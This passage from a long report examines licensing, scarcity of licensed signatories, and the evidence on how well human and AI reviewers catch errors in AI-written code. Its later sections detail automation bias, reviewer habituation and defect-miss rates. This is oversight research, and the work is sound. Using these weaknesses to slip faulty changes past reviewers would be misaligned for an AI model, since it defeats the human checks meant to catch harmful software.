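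The FDA (2013) approved Sedasys in May 2013, but only for light to moderate sedation of fairly healthy adults. Four hospitals were using it by mid-2015, according to Gizmodo Australia, and its maker withdrew it in March 2016.

Accounts of why Sedasys failed differ. MIT Technology Review points to poor sales after anaesthesiologists opposed it. *Case study*, from the US government's science statistics agency (NCSES), gives lack of demand as the root cause and notes that the machine suited too few procedures. *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system*, in Becker's ASC Review, adds that Johnson & Johnson was restructuring its medical device business. Payment may also have mattered. American insurers often paid the anaesthesiologist separately, while hospitals had to pay for the machine themselves, so using it could save insurers money without saving the hospital any.

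These explanations overlap. If the profession's objections contributed to the narrow approval, they also contributed to the weak demand. But the profession had reason to object, because propofol can stop a patient's breathing within minutes and a nurse might not be able to manage the emergency. Four hospitals are too few to show whether a more capable machine would have sold. Sedasys does show that a human role can survive after a regulator approves a machine to replace it, if hospitals don't want the machine.

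### What separates the cases

The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Role and outcome | Severity of a single failure | Time to react | Ease of measuring performance | Who bears liability | Strength of the profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operator: kept, with a lighter licence at some new plants | Could harm a whole region | Seconds to hours | Hard, because accidents are rare | Mainly the plant's owner and industry insurance | Moderate |
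| Radiologist reading mammograms: first reader kept, most second readings unnecessary in the trial | One missed cancer | Weeks or months | Possible, but takes years | Hospital and radiologist | Strong |
| Anaesthesiologist: kept, machine withdrawn | One death | Minutes | Moderate, because deaths are rare | Hospital, clinicians and possibly the maker | Strong |
| Taxi driver: moved to a company, sometimes with a remote supervisor | A few deaths | About a second | Easy for injuries, slow for deaths | Company, vehicle keeper or insurer | Weak |
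| Lift operator: dropped | A few deaths | Seconds | Easy | Building owner or maintenance firm | Moderate in some cities |
| Metro driver: dropped on some lines | Many deaths | Seconds | Easy | Operating company | Often strong |
| Doctor reading diabetic eye scans: dropped for one screening decision | One person's sight | Usually months | Easy, against expert grading | The maker, for LumineticsCore | Strong |
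| Doctor renewing prescriptions: on trial in Utah | One serious illness or death | Hours to months | Hard, because harm may go unnoticed | Unsettled | Strong |

The harm a failure could cause only partly explains which industries kept the licensed human. A metro crash could kill far more people than a badly sedated patient or a missed cancer, yet many metro lines have no drivers. The time available for a decision doesn't separate the cases either. Lifts and driverless taxis must react within seconds, which favours a machine, while a radiologist usually has plenty of time.

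A licensed role seems easier to drop when a company will pay for any harm, but that isn't enough. The owner of a nuclear plant already bears most of the liability and still needs licensed operators. Strong professions can delay or narrow a change, as pilots' unions did with the flight engineer, but Paris's metro drivers and America's eye doctors didn't prevent the changes in their fields.

Two conditions fit the outcomes better. The first is that the machine can reach a safe state without help. A lift stops, a train brakes, a taxi pulls over, and the eye-screening software refers the patient to a specialist. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, and switching off a sedation machine doesn't immediately restart a patient's breathing. America's new reactor rules come close to making this condition a legal test. The second is that people can measure the machine's performance often enough to trust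 it. Prescription renewals may meet neither condition, because a system that has no record of an overdue blood test can't detect that it should stop, and the harm may take months to appear.

Eight cases are too few to establish this. Even if each of the table's five factors were either high or low, they could combine in 32 ways, so several explanations would fit the eight outcomes equally well. Half of the cases are medical, and some outcomes may change. Anyone who looks for a pattern after seeing the results is likely to find one. The comparisons within one industry are stronger evidence because fewer other things differ. The reactor comparison supports the idea that having a safe state matters, and the one between Paris and London shows that money and politics can decide the outcome when similar technology is available.

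Some software meets both conditions. If a new notification feature starts failing, a monitoring system can detect the errors and restore the previous version within minutes. A program that calculates radiation doses may meet neither, because a patient can receive too much radiation before anyone notices the error. On this evidence, lawmakers would have a better reason to require a certifying verifier for the radiation program than for the notification feature.

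## What makes licensed signatories scarce

If lawmakers required a certifying verifier for dangerous software, they would need a supply of verifiers. A licence doesn't by itself make its holders scarce or expensive. Airline pilots need a licence, as do many civil engineers, but software developers don't. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, median annual pay in May 2024 was $226,600 for airline pilots, $133,080 for software developers and $99,590 for civil engineers. Pay depends partly on how hard the licence is to get and partly on how many licence holders the law requires someone to hire.

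### The 1,500-hour rule

Before 2013, American regional airlines often hired first officers with as little as 250 flight hours. After a Colgan Air flight stalled and crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people, Congress ordered a higher standard. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) required first officers to hold the same certificate as captains, which normally means being at least 23 with 1,500 hours. Military pilots can qualify with 750 hours, and graduates of approved aviation courses with 1,000 or 1,250. Many new pilots build their hours as flight instructors. At 60 hours a month, going from 250 to 1,500 takes almost 21 months.

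The pilots' union ALPA is certain that the 1,500-hour rule works. Its article *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (Perkinson, 2026) reports nearly 1,100 deaths in US airline accidents in the 20 years before the rule, and a 99.8% fall in the fatality rate from then to 2024. That comparison can't isolate the effect of flight hours, because the same law also brought in better stall training and stricter limits on working hours. The hours requirement took effect only in 2013, when the airlines it covers had already gone more than four years without a fatal crash on a passenger flight.

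More direct evidence is scarce. American Action Forum's *Flight Hours Rule Fails to Address Safety* quotes the FAA's accident office as finding "little relationship" between the 1,500-hour requirement and accidents. But the Flight Safety Foundation reports that the FAA listed 31 airline accidents that the proposed standards as a whole might have mitigated. In 50 major accidents involving US airlines between 1991 and 2010, only two first officers had fewer than 1,500 hours, and investigators didn't blame pilot performance in either case. These figures don't account for how many low-hour first officers were flying, which weakens them as evidence. The Colgan first officer had 2,244 hours at the time of the crash, but fewer than 1,500 when the airline hired her.

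The best direct comparison comes from Australia, where airlines could still hire pilots with few hours. *A Measure of Time* (Werfelman, 2012) describes 287 short jet flights on which trained observers recorded whether each approach met standard criteria for speed, height and configuration. First officers with 1,500 hours or fewer did as well as the others, though they disconnected the autopilot later, at an average of 655 feet instead of 1,168. But these were all normal flights, and captains may have kept the harder ones for themselves or for experienced colleagues. The study can't show how a pilot with 300 hours would handle a stall at night in icing conditions.

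The rule may even have lowered the quality of some recruits. One regional airline compared 184 pilots hired after the rule took effect with 232 hired several years earlier. The later group had more flight hours, but more of them needed extra training and fewer completed the course, perhaps because the airline was choosing from a smaller pool.

The Air Current, an aviation publication, doubts that anyone will ever establish a link between hours and accidents, but suggests that the rule helped safety indirectly by empowering pilots to push back. That is plausible, because an airline that can't easily replace its pilots has more reason to listen when one refuses to fly. A certifying verifier would need the same freedom to refuse, and scarcity might protect that freedom better than a contract clause.

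### Whether there was a pilot shortage

After the pandemic, regional airlines said they couldn't hire enough pilots. In 2022 Republic Airways asked the FAA to let graduates of its academy qualify with 750 flight hours, and the FAA refused. Perkinson calls the shortage "hypothetical, short-lived". For *Aviation Workforce*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, interviewed 29 airlines, flying schools and other organisations, some of which blamed a lack of pilots for cuts in regional service.

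Pay trends suggest that both sides were partly right. According to GAO, average pay for first-year first officers at regional airlines rose 79%, from about $52 an hour in 2021 to about $93 in 2024. The number of pilot certifications grew by about 10% between 2017 and 2024, mostly from 2021 onwards. So there was a shortage at $52 an hour, and higher pay probably helped to end it. Late aircraft deliveries also helped, because they slowed hiring at the larger airlines in 2024 and fewer regional pilots left to join them. Pilots have kept their higher pay so far. In November 2026, Aero Crew News' *ALPA Pilots at PSA Airlines Secure Contract Extension and New Pay Scales* (2026) announced a deal with binding pay improvements at one regional airline until April 2030.

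Higher pay attracts pilots but doesn't reduce the number an airline needs. An airliner that flies 11 hours a day spends about 4,000 hours a year in the air, and US rules limit an airline pilot to 1,000 hours a year. The airline needs at least four captains and four first officers for that aircraft, and more to cover training, holidays and illness. An autopilot that does more of the flying doesn't change these numbers. Type ratings make the shortage worse, because a spare Airbus captain can't fill in on a Boeing.

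Airline pilots must also stop at 65. *How Congress Might Ease the Pilot Shortage* (Lengell, 2022) describes a debate in Congress over raising that age. Regional airlines wanted 67, while the pilots' union, ALPA, wanted to keep 65. Congress kept the limit at 65 when it reauthorized the FAA in 2024, and a year later the UN's aviation agency rejected the airlines' request to raise its own limit for international flights. If pilots work from 25 to 65, raising the limit to 67 would add at most 5% to their number, and less in practice because some retire early or fail their medical.

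The safety case for an age limit is hard to test while the limit is in force. When the limit for airline pilots was 60, the FAA's *Pilot Age & Accident Rates Report 3* compared accidents per hour flown by professional pilots of different ages, but its data on pilots over 60 could come only from charter and commuter services. Design professionals face no such limit and can seal drawings for as long as they keep their licences. Building Enclosure reports that 14% of American architects are over 65 and only 3% are under 30.

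### The exam that far more engineers suddenly passed

Fifteen US states and territories license structural engineers separately from other professional engineers, according to *Engineering Forum* (Nogle, 2025), a presentation to NCEES, the national council of licensing boards. Twelve of them reserve some or all structural design for these engineers, typically the design of hospitals, large schools and buildings above about four storeys.

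Candidates must pass separate tests on vertical forces, such as weight and snow, and on lateral forces, such as wind and earthquakes. Each test has a multiple-choice "breadth" section and a harder "depth" section on either buildings or bridges. In April 2024 the exam moved from paper to computers. Josephson (2024), a structural engineer, says in the editorial *What in the World Is Going On With the New Computer-Based Structural* that the exam grew from 16 hours to 21 and that candidates now had to pass all four sections separately. Candidates complained that they were short of time and could open only one reference document at once.

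NCEES added an hour to each depth section from April 2026. Pass rates for first-time candidates then changed as follows:

| Section | April 2024 to June 2025 | July 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical, breadth | 46% | 44% |
| Lateral, breadth | 45% | 45% |
| Vertical, depth, buildings | 13% | 54% |
| Lateral, depth, buildings | 18% | 63% |
| Vertical, depth, bridges | 32% | 37% |
| Lateral, depth, bridges | 48% | 63% |

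The later figures come from *Structural*, the official NCEES page for the exam. Repeat candidates improved even more on the buildings sections, from 16% to 68% on vertical forces and from 21% to 73% on lateral forces.

Greater competence is unlikely to explain the fourfold jump in pass rates, since pass rates hardly moved on the breadth sections, which got no extra time. The extra hour probably explains part of the jump, but NCEES may also have changed the pass mark, and candidates had had two years to get used to the format. Bridge candidates got the same extra hour and improved much less, although only 78 of them sat the latest depth sections for the first time. Whatever the causes, many engineers who failed in 2024 were probably good enough to pass a better-designed exam, so the states that turned them away were short of licensed engineers more than skilled ones.

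The low pass rates may also have discouraged candidates. The number of structural examinees fell from 2,460 in NCEES's *Squared* (2025) to 2,018 in the following year's edition, though some engineers had probably hurried to take the last paper exam. A candidate who passes everything at the first attempt pays $1,400 in exam fees, and each depth section is offered only twice a year. *Read Watch Listen Career Roadblock Computer Based Test CBT Format of SE*, from the structural engineers' association NCSEA, features a candidate who had spent hundreds of hours on the exam and still hadn't finished.

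### Borders and insurance

An engineer needs a licence in every state where they offer services. NCEES's *Squared* (2026) counts 1,021,124 engineering licences in 2025, of which 537,991 belonged to residents of the state that issued them, so there are nearly two licences for each engineer. Wyoming had 1,173 resident licence holders and 7,657 from elsewhere. The paperwork rarely stops a determined engineer from getting another licence, since every state uses the same national exams, but it takes time and money.

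Since 2020, Idaho has made it easier for people licensed in other states to get a licence there. The American Council of Engineering Companies, a lobby group for engineering firms, opposes such "universal licensure" laws. NCEES's *Minutes of the Participating Organizations Liaison Council* (2026) record its view that these laws weaken the boards' power to check applicants, and would be unnecessary if every board processed out-of-state licences promptly. The group's members also have a commercial reason to prefer the current system, because they already hold the licences that a newcomer would need.

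Insurance can also make signatories scarce even when many people are qualified. Suppose an engineer charges $10,000 for a review that carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of a $5 million claim. The expected cost of the claim is $5,000, or half the fee, before the insurer adds its own costs and a margin for uncertainty. If the insurer can't estimate the risk, it may refuse to cover the work at any price.

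Licensed signatories can become scarce when they can't get insurance, as happened in Britain after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017. Mortgage lenders began asking for a form on which a qualified professional stated whether a building's outer walls were a fire risk. Many professionals couldn't get insurance for signing it, and flat owners waited months to sell. In 2022 the government launched a state-backed insurance scheme for the people who signed. Pilots rarely have trouble getting insurance, because the airline buys it.

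### What licensing does to pay and quality

Restricting entry raises pay because clients compete for fewer people. The effect is larger when clients can't easily do without the service. If a 10% rise in price makes them buy 5% less, removing 10% of the suppliers raises the price by about 20%. A licence that is hard to get therefore raises pay most when the law also requires a licence holder's signature, because clients can't easily buy less.

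The economists Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas studied occupations that some US states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing raised wages by about 15% and reduced employment by about 29%. Consumers seemed to value licensed work more, which made up for most of the higher prices, but workers and consumers together still lost. Because the estimates come from occupations on which states disagree, we can infer little from them about structural engineers, whom every state licenses, or airline pilots, whom the federal government licenses.

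Studies of whether licensing improves quality have mixed results. Research by Mark Anderson and colleagues found that maternal deaths fell by about 7% when American states and cities began licensing midwives in the early twentieth century. In a study of home repairs booked online, Chiara Farronato and colleagues found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices but not with more satisfied customers. The difference makes sense if licensing helps most when the worst practitioners are dangerous and customers can't identify them. A customer can see a badly painted wall, but not a weak steel connection or a flaw in a payment system.

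High pay doesn't show whether skill or permission is scarce, because a shortage of either raises pay. Relaxing the rule is a better test. If many more people then qualify and failures don't increase, the rule was probably keeping out capable people. Many more people have qualified since the structural exam was relaxed, but it will take years of buildings to show whether failures increase. On the ordinary professional engineer exam, pass rates peak at four years of experience and then decline, according to NCEES. People who take the exam late may be weaker candidates, but the pattern also suggests that the exam measures something other than the judgement engineers gain over a career.

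### Losing the work that trained people

Juniors traditionally learned judgement by doing work that seniors didn't want, such as checking dimensions, running routine calculations and fixing small bugs, and by having their mistakes corrected. Automation takes over this work first because it is simple and easy to check. The Australian first officers who left the autopilot on for longer also got less practice at flying by hand.

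Surgery is a well-documented example. Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn at work, found that trainees in conventional operations had to help because the surgeon needed another pair of hands. A surgeon using a robot could do most of the operation alone, so many trainees mainly watched. They still qualified, often without enough practice to become good at robotic surgery.

In software, the problem starts with getting hired. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in payroll records that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older developers held up. In March 2026 Anthropic's economists reported that young people were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI, though the result was barely statistically significant. These declines may have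 causes other than AI. Technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and higher interest rates made them cut back before AI could do much of a junior's job.

The number of people entering engineering has not fallen in the same way. In the 2025 fiscal year, 57,902 people took the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, the most since it moved to computers. Licensing may help, because states generally require about four years of experience before an engineer can qualify, so a firm that wants licensed engineers later has to employ juniors now. But requiring experience doesn't guarantee that it is useful. In an interview that NCEES published in June 2026, Aimee McAuliffe of Oregon's land surveyors' association said young people were showing interest in surveying and then drifting away because small firms had no system for training them.

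A rough calculation shows how slowly a fall in junior hiring would reduce the number of licensed engineers. NCEES's figures imply that about 59.2% of the 29,838 attempts at the professional engineer exam succeeded in 2025. If each engineer keeps a licence for 35 years, then:

new engineers = 29,838 × 0.592 = about 17,700 a year

departures = 537,991 / 35 = about 15,400 a year

The profession grows by about 2,300 people a year. If firms hired a fifth fewer graduates from today, that growth would continue for four years, because the people about to qualify are already at work. After that, only about 14,100 would qualify each year and the profession would shrink by about 1,300 a year. Ten years after the cut, it would still be slightly larger than today. Once anybody noticed a shortage, new recruits would need another four years to qualify.

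The calculation assumes that everyone who passes is newly licensed and that everyone with a licence is working, and neither is quite true. It also counts licences but doesn't measure skill. If the juniors who remained spent their four years approving an AI system's calculations, the number of engineers could hold steady while their judgement declined.

### Which kinds of scarcity would reach software

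No rule yet requires a signatory for each software product, and without such a rule few people would seek a licence. NCEES offered a professional engineer exam in software from 2013 but dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it over five sittings. The nuclear engineering exam had only 13 first-time takers in 2024, according to Nogle, and NCEES committees recommended suspending or abolishing it. The work in both fields is difficult, but few employers need anyone with the licence.

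If lawmakers required signatures, the demand for certifiers would depend mostly on what had to be signed. Anthropic reports 30,000 changes a day, which would take 15,000 hours to review at 30 minutes each. If a certifier can review carefully for five hours a day, Anthropic alone would need 3,000 certifiers. A rule covering only the specification of each dangerous system might require just a few.

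A new profession would also begin with no members. Suppose the law required 50,000 certifiers, and 10,000 people a year started four years of supervised practice, of whom 60% eventually passed an exam. After the first four years, 6,000 would qualify each year, so filling the posts would take more than 12 years in total, even if nobody left. The first trainees would have no certifiers to supervise them. Lawmakers usually solve this by giving licences to people already doing the work, which would let in some programmers who would have failed the exam.

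Certifiers would need to know the particular codebase, which would limit them much as type ratings limit pilots, even if no law required it. Someone who had spent five years on a hospital's dosing software couldn't safely sign for a bank's payment system the following week. State borders would matter more than they do for buildings, because an app may have users in all fifty states. A federal licence would avoid that problem. A mandatory retirement age seems unlikely, but the programmers who learned their trade before AI wrote most of the code will still retire eventually.

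Insurance could be the tightest limit at first. Insurers have long records of crashes and collapsed buildings, but little experience with individuals signing for AI-written code. If insurers refused to cover certifiers, the only people willing to sign would be those with no assets to lose and employees whose companies promised to pay any claim.

A severe shortage could also end the requirement that caused it. McAuliffe warned that when licensed surveyors are scarce, projects stall and the argument against requiring a licence gains support. NCEES counted 245 bills affecting its member boards in 48 states in the 2025 fiscal year, many of them proposing to change the boards or the requirements for a licence. Software companies that had to delay releases for months because they couldn't find a certifier would have the motive and the money to lobby for similar bills.

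## Whether human checkers catch the errors of automated systems

If a certifier's signature is meant to prevent failures as well as settle who pays for them, its value depends on how well people check machines' work. Psychologists have studied this since the 1940s, mostly with radar operators, pilots and doctors. Experiments on people checking AI-written code are much newer, and most of their results are discouraging.

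### Watching for rare failures

During the Second World War, British radar operators missed more signals the longer they stayed on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem by having people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. In 1948 he reported that they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Bainbridge's warning about operators who watch machines on which little happens is based on research of this kind.

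People also miss more faults when faults are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. Faults are usually rare in code review too, because most changes are harmless.

Reliable automation makes people less watchful, especially when they have other work to do. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in 1993 with a simple flight simulation. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one. They caught about 82% of its failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when its reliability was constant. Volunteers who only had to watch the engine gauges caught most of the failures.

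In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues gave some students an automated aid for a similar task and gave others only the gauges. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges in front of them were correct.

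Code reviewers can take breaks, so Mackworth's finding is less of a problem for them. But when AI-written code is good, they still face both rare faults and a system that is usually reliable.

### Which skills pilots lose

In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and gradually took away the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who said they actively followed what the automation was doing tended to keep these skills better.

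The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation, so it can't show how much skill its 16 pilots had lost. It still suggests that occasional hand-flying isn't enough to preserve the skills a checker needs. A programmer could practise the equivalent skills by predicting what an AI-written program will do before running it.

### Doctors shown wrong suggestions

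In the best-known experiment on radiologists, published in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. They deliberately made some of its suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were right only 46% of the time.

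In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect with a modern chatbot. They gave 44 doctors, all trained in using AI, six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received wrong advice in three of the cases. Its diagnostic scores averaged 73%, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice contained no planted errors.

These experiments show what happens when the software is wrong, but not whether doctors do better with it overall. In the Swedish mammography trial, which used real and usually helpful software, screening with AI found more cancers than two radiologists did without it.

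### Programmers checking AI-written code

The usual baseline for software predates AI assistants. LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) cites 2008 research by Capers Jones, in which formal inspections found 60–65% of hidden defects and most forms of testing found about 30%. A formal inspection was a meeting of several people with assigned roles, so one colleague reading a change on a screen would probably find fewer defects.

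*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent experiment. Thirty-six people, mostly programmers of intermediate skill, used an AI agent to write six short Python functions. In two of the six tasks, the agent produced code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, but they fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%.

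Participants did more than run the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness doesn't explain most of the failures. But often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should have been zero. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of those they looked at it and didn't see what it meant.

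In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, participants still rated their confidence that the program met its requirements at four or five out of five. A manager would therefore learn little about whether a defect remains by asking reviewers how sure they are.

People do no better when they review a statement of what a program should do, which matters because under the evidence-based view, certifiers would read specifications instead of code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 programmers short Python functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a line of code stating something that must be true of the function's result. The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart but were too ready to accept. They were about equally confident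 in their judgments of both kinds.

One function in the experiment returned the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returned [1]. The incorrect assertion required [1, 1], and only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the mistake. Explanations in plain English didn't improve accuracy overall, and programmers were more confident with an incomplete explanation than with none.

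The two experiments had different results on experience. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. Kaufman and Murali found no effect of programming experience. Knowing what to test may matter more when people can run the code than when they have to judge one line of logic by reading it.

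The high error rates in both experiments probably made human reviewers look better than they would at work. Two-thirds of the programs in the first experiment, and about half the assertions in the second, started out wrong. If Wolfe's finding about rare targets applies to code, the same people would miss a larger share of errors at work, where errors are rarer. On the other hand, professionals reviewing a system they know well might notice things that strangers to the code would not.

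### What happens outside the laboratory

Records from real projects can show whether reviewers become less careful over time. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' changes to open-source software over seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on particular lines fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

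The agents may have improved, in which case it would make sense for reviewers to approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no measure of the code's quality. They also found that reviews arrived later, after a median of 13.5 hours instead of 3.9, which suggests a growing queue.

Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code doesn't seem to solve the problem. In Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues' *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They looked at the labelled code for longer, up to 60% longer for a complicated passage, but their eyes moved through it in steps of the same size, which suggests they read it no more closely. The experiment didn't measure how many faults they found.

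Many software changes get no human check whose accuracy could be measured. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes in its GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing for the rest. Open-source projects often have few volunteers, so review rates at a bank may differ.

Security flaws are a particular worry because software can work perfectly for its users and still let an attacker in. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an early user study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. There is little recent controlled evidence on how many such flaws human reviewers catch in AI-written code, but an older experiment on ordinary code offers some hope. Larissa Braz and colleagues reported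 in 2022 that developers were about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability when asked to look for security problems. Adding a checklist brought no clear further benefit.

### Adding an AI reviewer

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an early, now dated experiment on people working with AI reviewers. In it, 29 developers reviewed small programs containing planted problems, sometimes starting from a review by GPT-4. They found a median of 50% of the problems with or without its help. Using GPT-4 saved them no time, because they had to read and check its comments. They also concentrated on the lines it had flagged. The paper recommends that people finish their own review before seeing the AI's.

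AI reviewers have improved a lot since then. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 past changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. The best model available in February 2026 named the bug in its top five comments in 47.7% of cases, and the best in July did so in 71.9%, for about $3 per review. Detection rates were up to 25.5 percentage points lower on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider system.

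AI reviewers' measured accuracy depends heavily on which bugs they are tested on. The reviewers in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) accepted only about 1% of programs with planted bugs, but wrongly rejected 14–16% of a set of carefully checked correct programs. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used 55 harder cases, all faulty changes that AI agents had written and that had already passed a set of tests. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed each change at three levels of effort, and even the best combination of model and effort level accepted 45% of them. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% at its lowest effort setting, and more effort reduced that share. But for 32 of the 55 changes, it's debatable whether the original request ruled out the behaviour that Shen and colleagues counted as wrong.

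Security reviews have a similar range of results. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that the tool often missed serious, well-known weaknesses and commented on style instead. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models asked to review their own code for security flaws identified 70 of 89 programs that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable. The models had written those flaws moments before, so a separate review was clearly worth having, even when the same model did it.

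People and AI reviewers also notice different things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the text files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. In 109 of 139 cases where a person and an AI reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern the AI had missed. People more often objected that something was missing, untrue or out of date, while the AI reviewers commented more on formatting. The best of three AI reviewers reproduced only 3.9% of 1,912 human concerns, though this test gave no credit for valid concerns that no person had raised.

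The programmers Kaufman and Murali studied struggled to find logical mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that people were relatively weak at catching severe bugs but better than AI at spotting problems that make code hard to maintain. These results support Sion and April's plan to leave the code to automated checks and have people judge the requirements.

### How errors get through two reviewers

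Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a month, 20 of them harmful, and a reviewer catches 60% of the harmful ones, so eight get through. AI agents then quadruple the volume, with the same proportion of harmful changes. If the reviewer still caught 60%, 32 would get through. But the reviewer now has a quarter of the time for each change. If the catch rate fell to 30% as a result, 56 would get through, seven times as many as before.

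How much a second reviewer who also catches 30% would add depends on whether the two reviewers tend to miss the same faults. If their errors are independent, the second catches about 30% of the 56 harmful changes that the first missed, or about 17. If they tend to miss the same faults, the second adds less. For example, if the second reviewer catches 24 of the 80 harmful changes but the first had already caught 18 of those, the second review adds only six.

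| Situation | Harmful changes | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 changes, one reviewer who catches 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 4,000 changes, one reviewer who catches 60% | 80 | 48 | 32 |
| 4,000 changes, one reviewer who catches 30% | 80 | 24 | 56 |
| The same, plus a second reviewer with independent errors | 80 | 41 | 39 |
| The same, plus a second reviewer with correlated errors | 80 | 30 | 50 |

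Yang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how correlated people and AI are. Their best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Half the bugs in the test were of each kind, so the two together would have caught:

50% + (50% × 64.2%) = 82.1%

If the human and AI reviewers' errors had been independent, the combined figure would have been about 86%. Their errors overlapped only modestly, and adding an AI reviewer to a person would still have caught most of what the person missed. The 50% for human reviewers results from how Yang and colleagues assembled the test, so it doesn't measure how many bugs people catch.

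False alarms also matter. Suppose an AI reviewer first checks all 4,000 changes, catching 79 of the 80 harmful ones and wrongly rejecting 15% of the 3,920 harmless ones. A person then reviews the 667 rejected changes, about one in eight of which is harmful. That person can spend six times as long on each change as if they had to review all 4,000, and encounters faults often enough to stay alert. But if the faults were as subtle as those in Shen and colleagues' experiment, about 36 harmful changes would get past the AI without a person seeing them.

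### Conditions that make checking work

A checker needs information that didn't come from the system under review. The person who tested a charge against an equal refund had such information, because they could work out the right answer from knowing what a refund is. Asking the agent whether its own code was correct added much less. A second person who relies on the same source may not help either. Skitka and colleagues later found that two-person crews were just as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Two people can still correct each other if each works out the situation separately, as when pilots in the A350 simulator discussed a diversion and realised that the airport was closed.

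The workload must also be small enough for people to check carefully. In 2006 the software company SmartBear analysed about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco and found that reviewers who went faster than about 450 lines an hour usually found fewer defects per line than average. SmartBear sells review tools, but its finding is a useful warning for teams whose agents can write 450 lines in a minute. LeadDev reports that Honeycomb, a software company, had about twice as many changes to review as a year earlier but only 40% more engineers. Honeycomb's Liz Fong-Jones said that people who review code all day "become tired and start stamping" everything.

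Planting errors for reviewers to find could keep them in practice. Airports already insert images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners see, and Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer targets after short sessions with many targets and immediate feedback. The evidence for software is thinner. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes an exercise in which 917 students received AI-written code, to which the teachers' system had sometimes added bugs. The students solved the problem in about 90% of sessions. This shows that the method is practical in a classroom, but it does not show whether the method makes people better reviewers later.

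In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. They aimed their checks better rather than checking more often. The effect of a single obvious failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after one, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it needs repeating. If it holds, an annual training course would do little, and reviewers would need planted faults mixed into their normal work.

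Finally, a checker needs time to think and to act on what they find. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time presumably went on making the repair, so doubling everyone's time wouldn't necessarily double the defects they caught. A certifier also needs enough time before release to get a problem fixed.

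### The effect of being answerable

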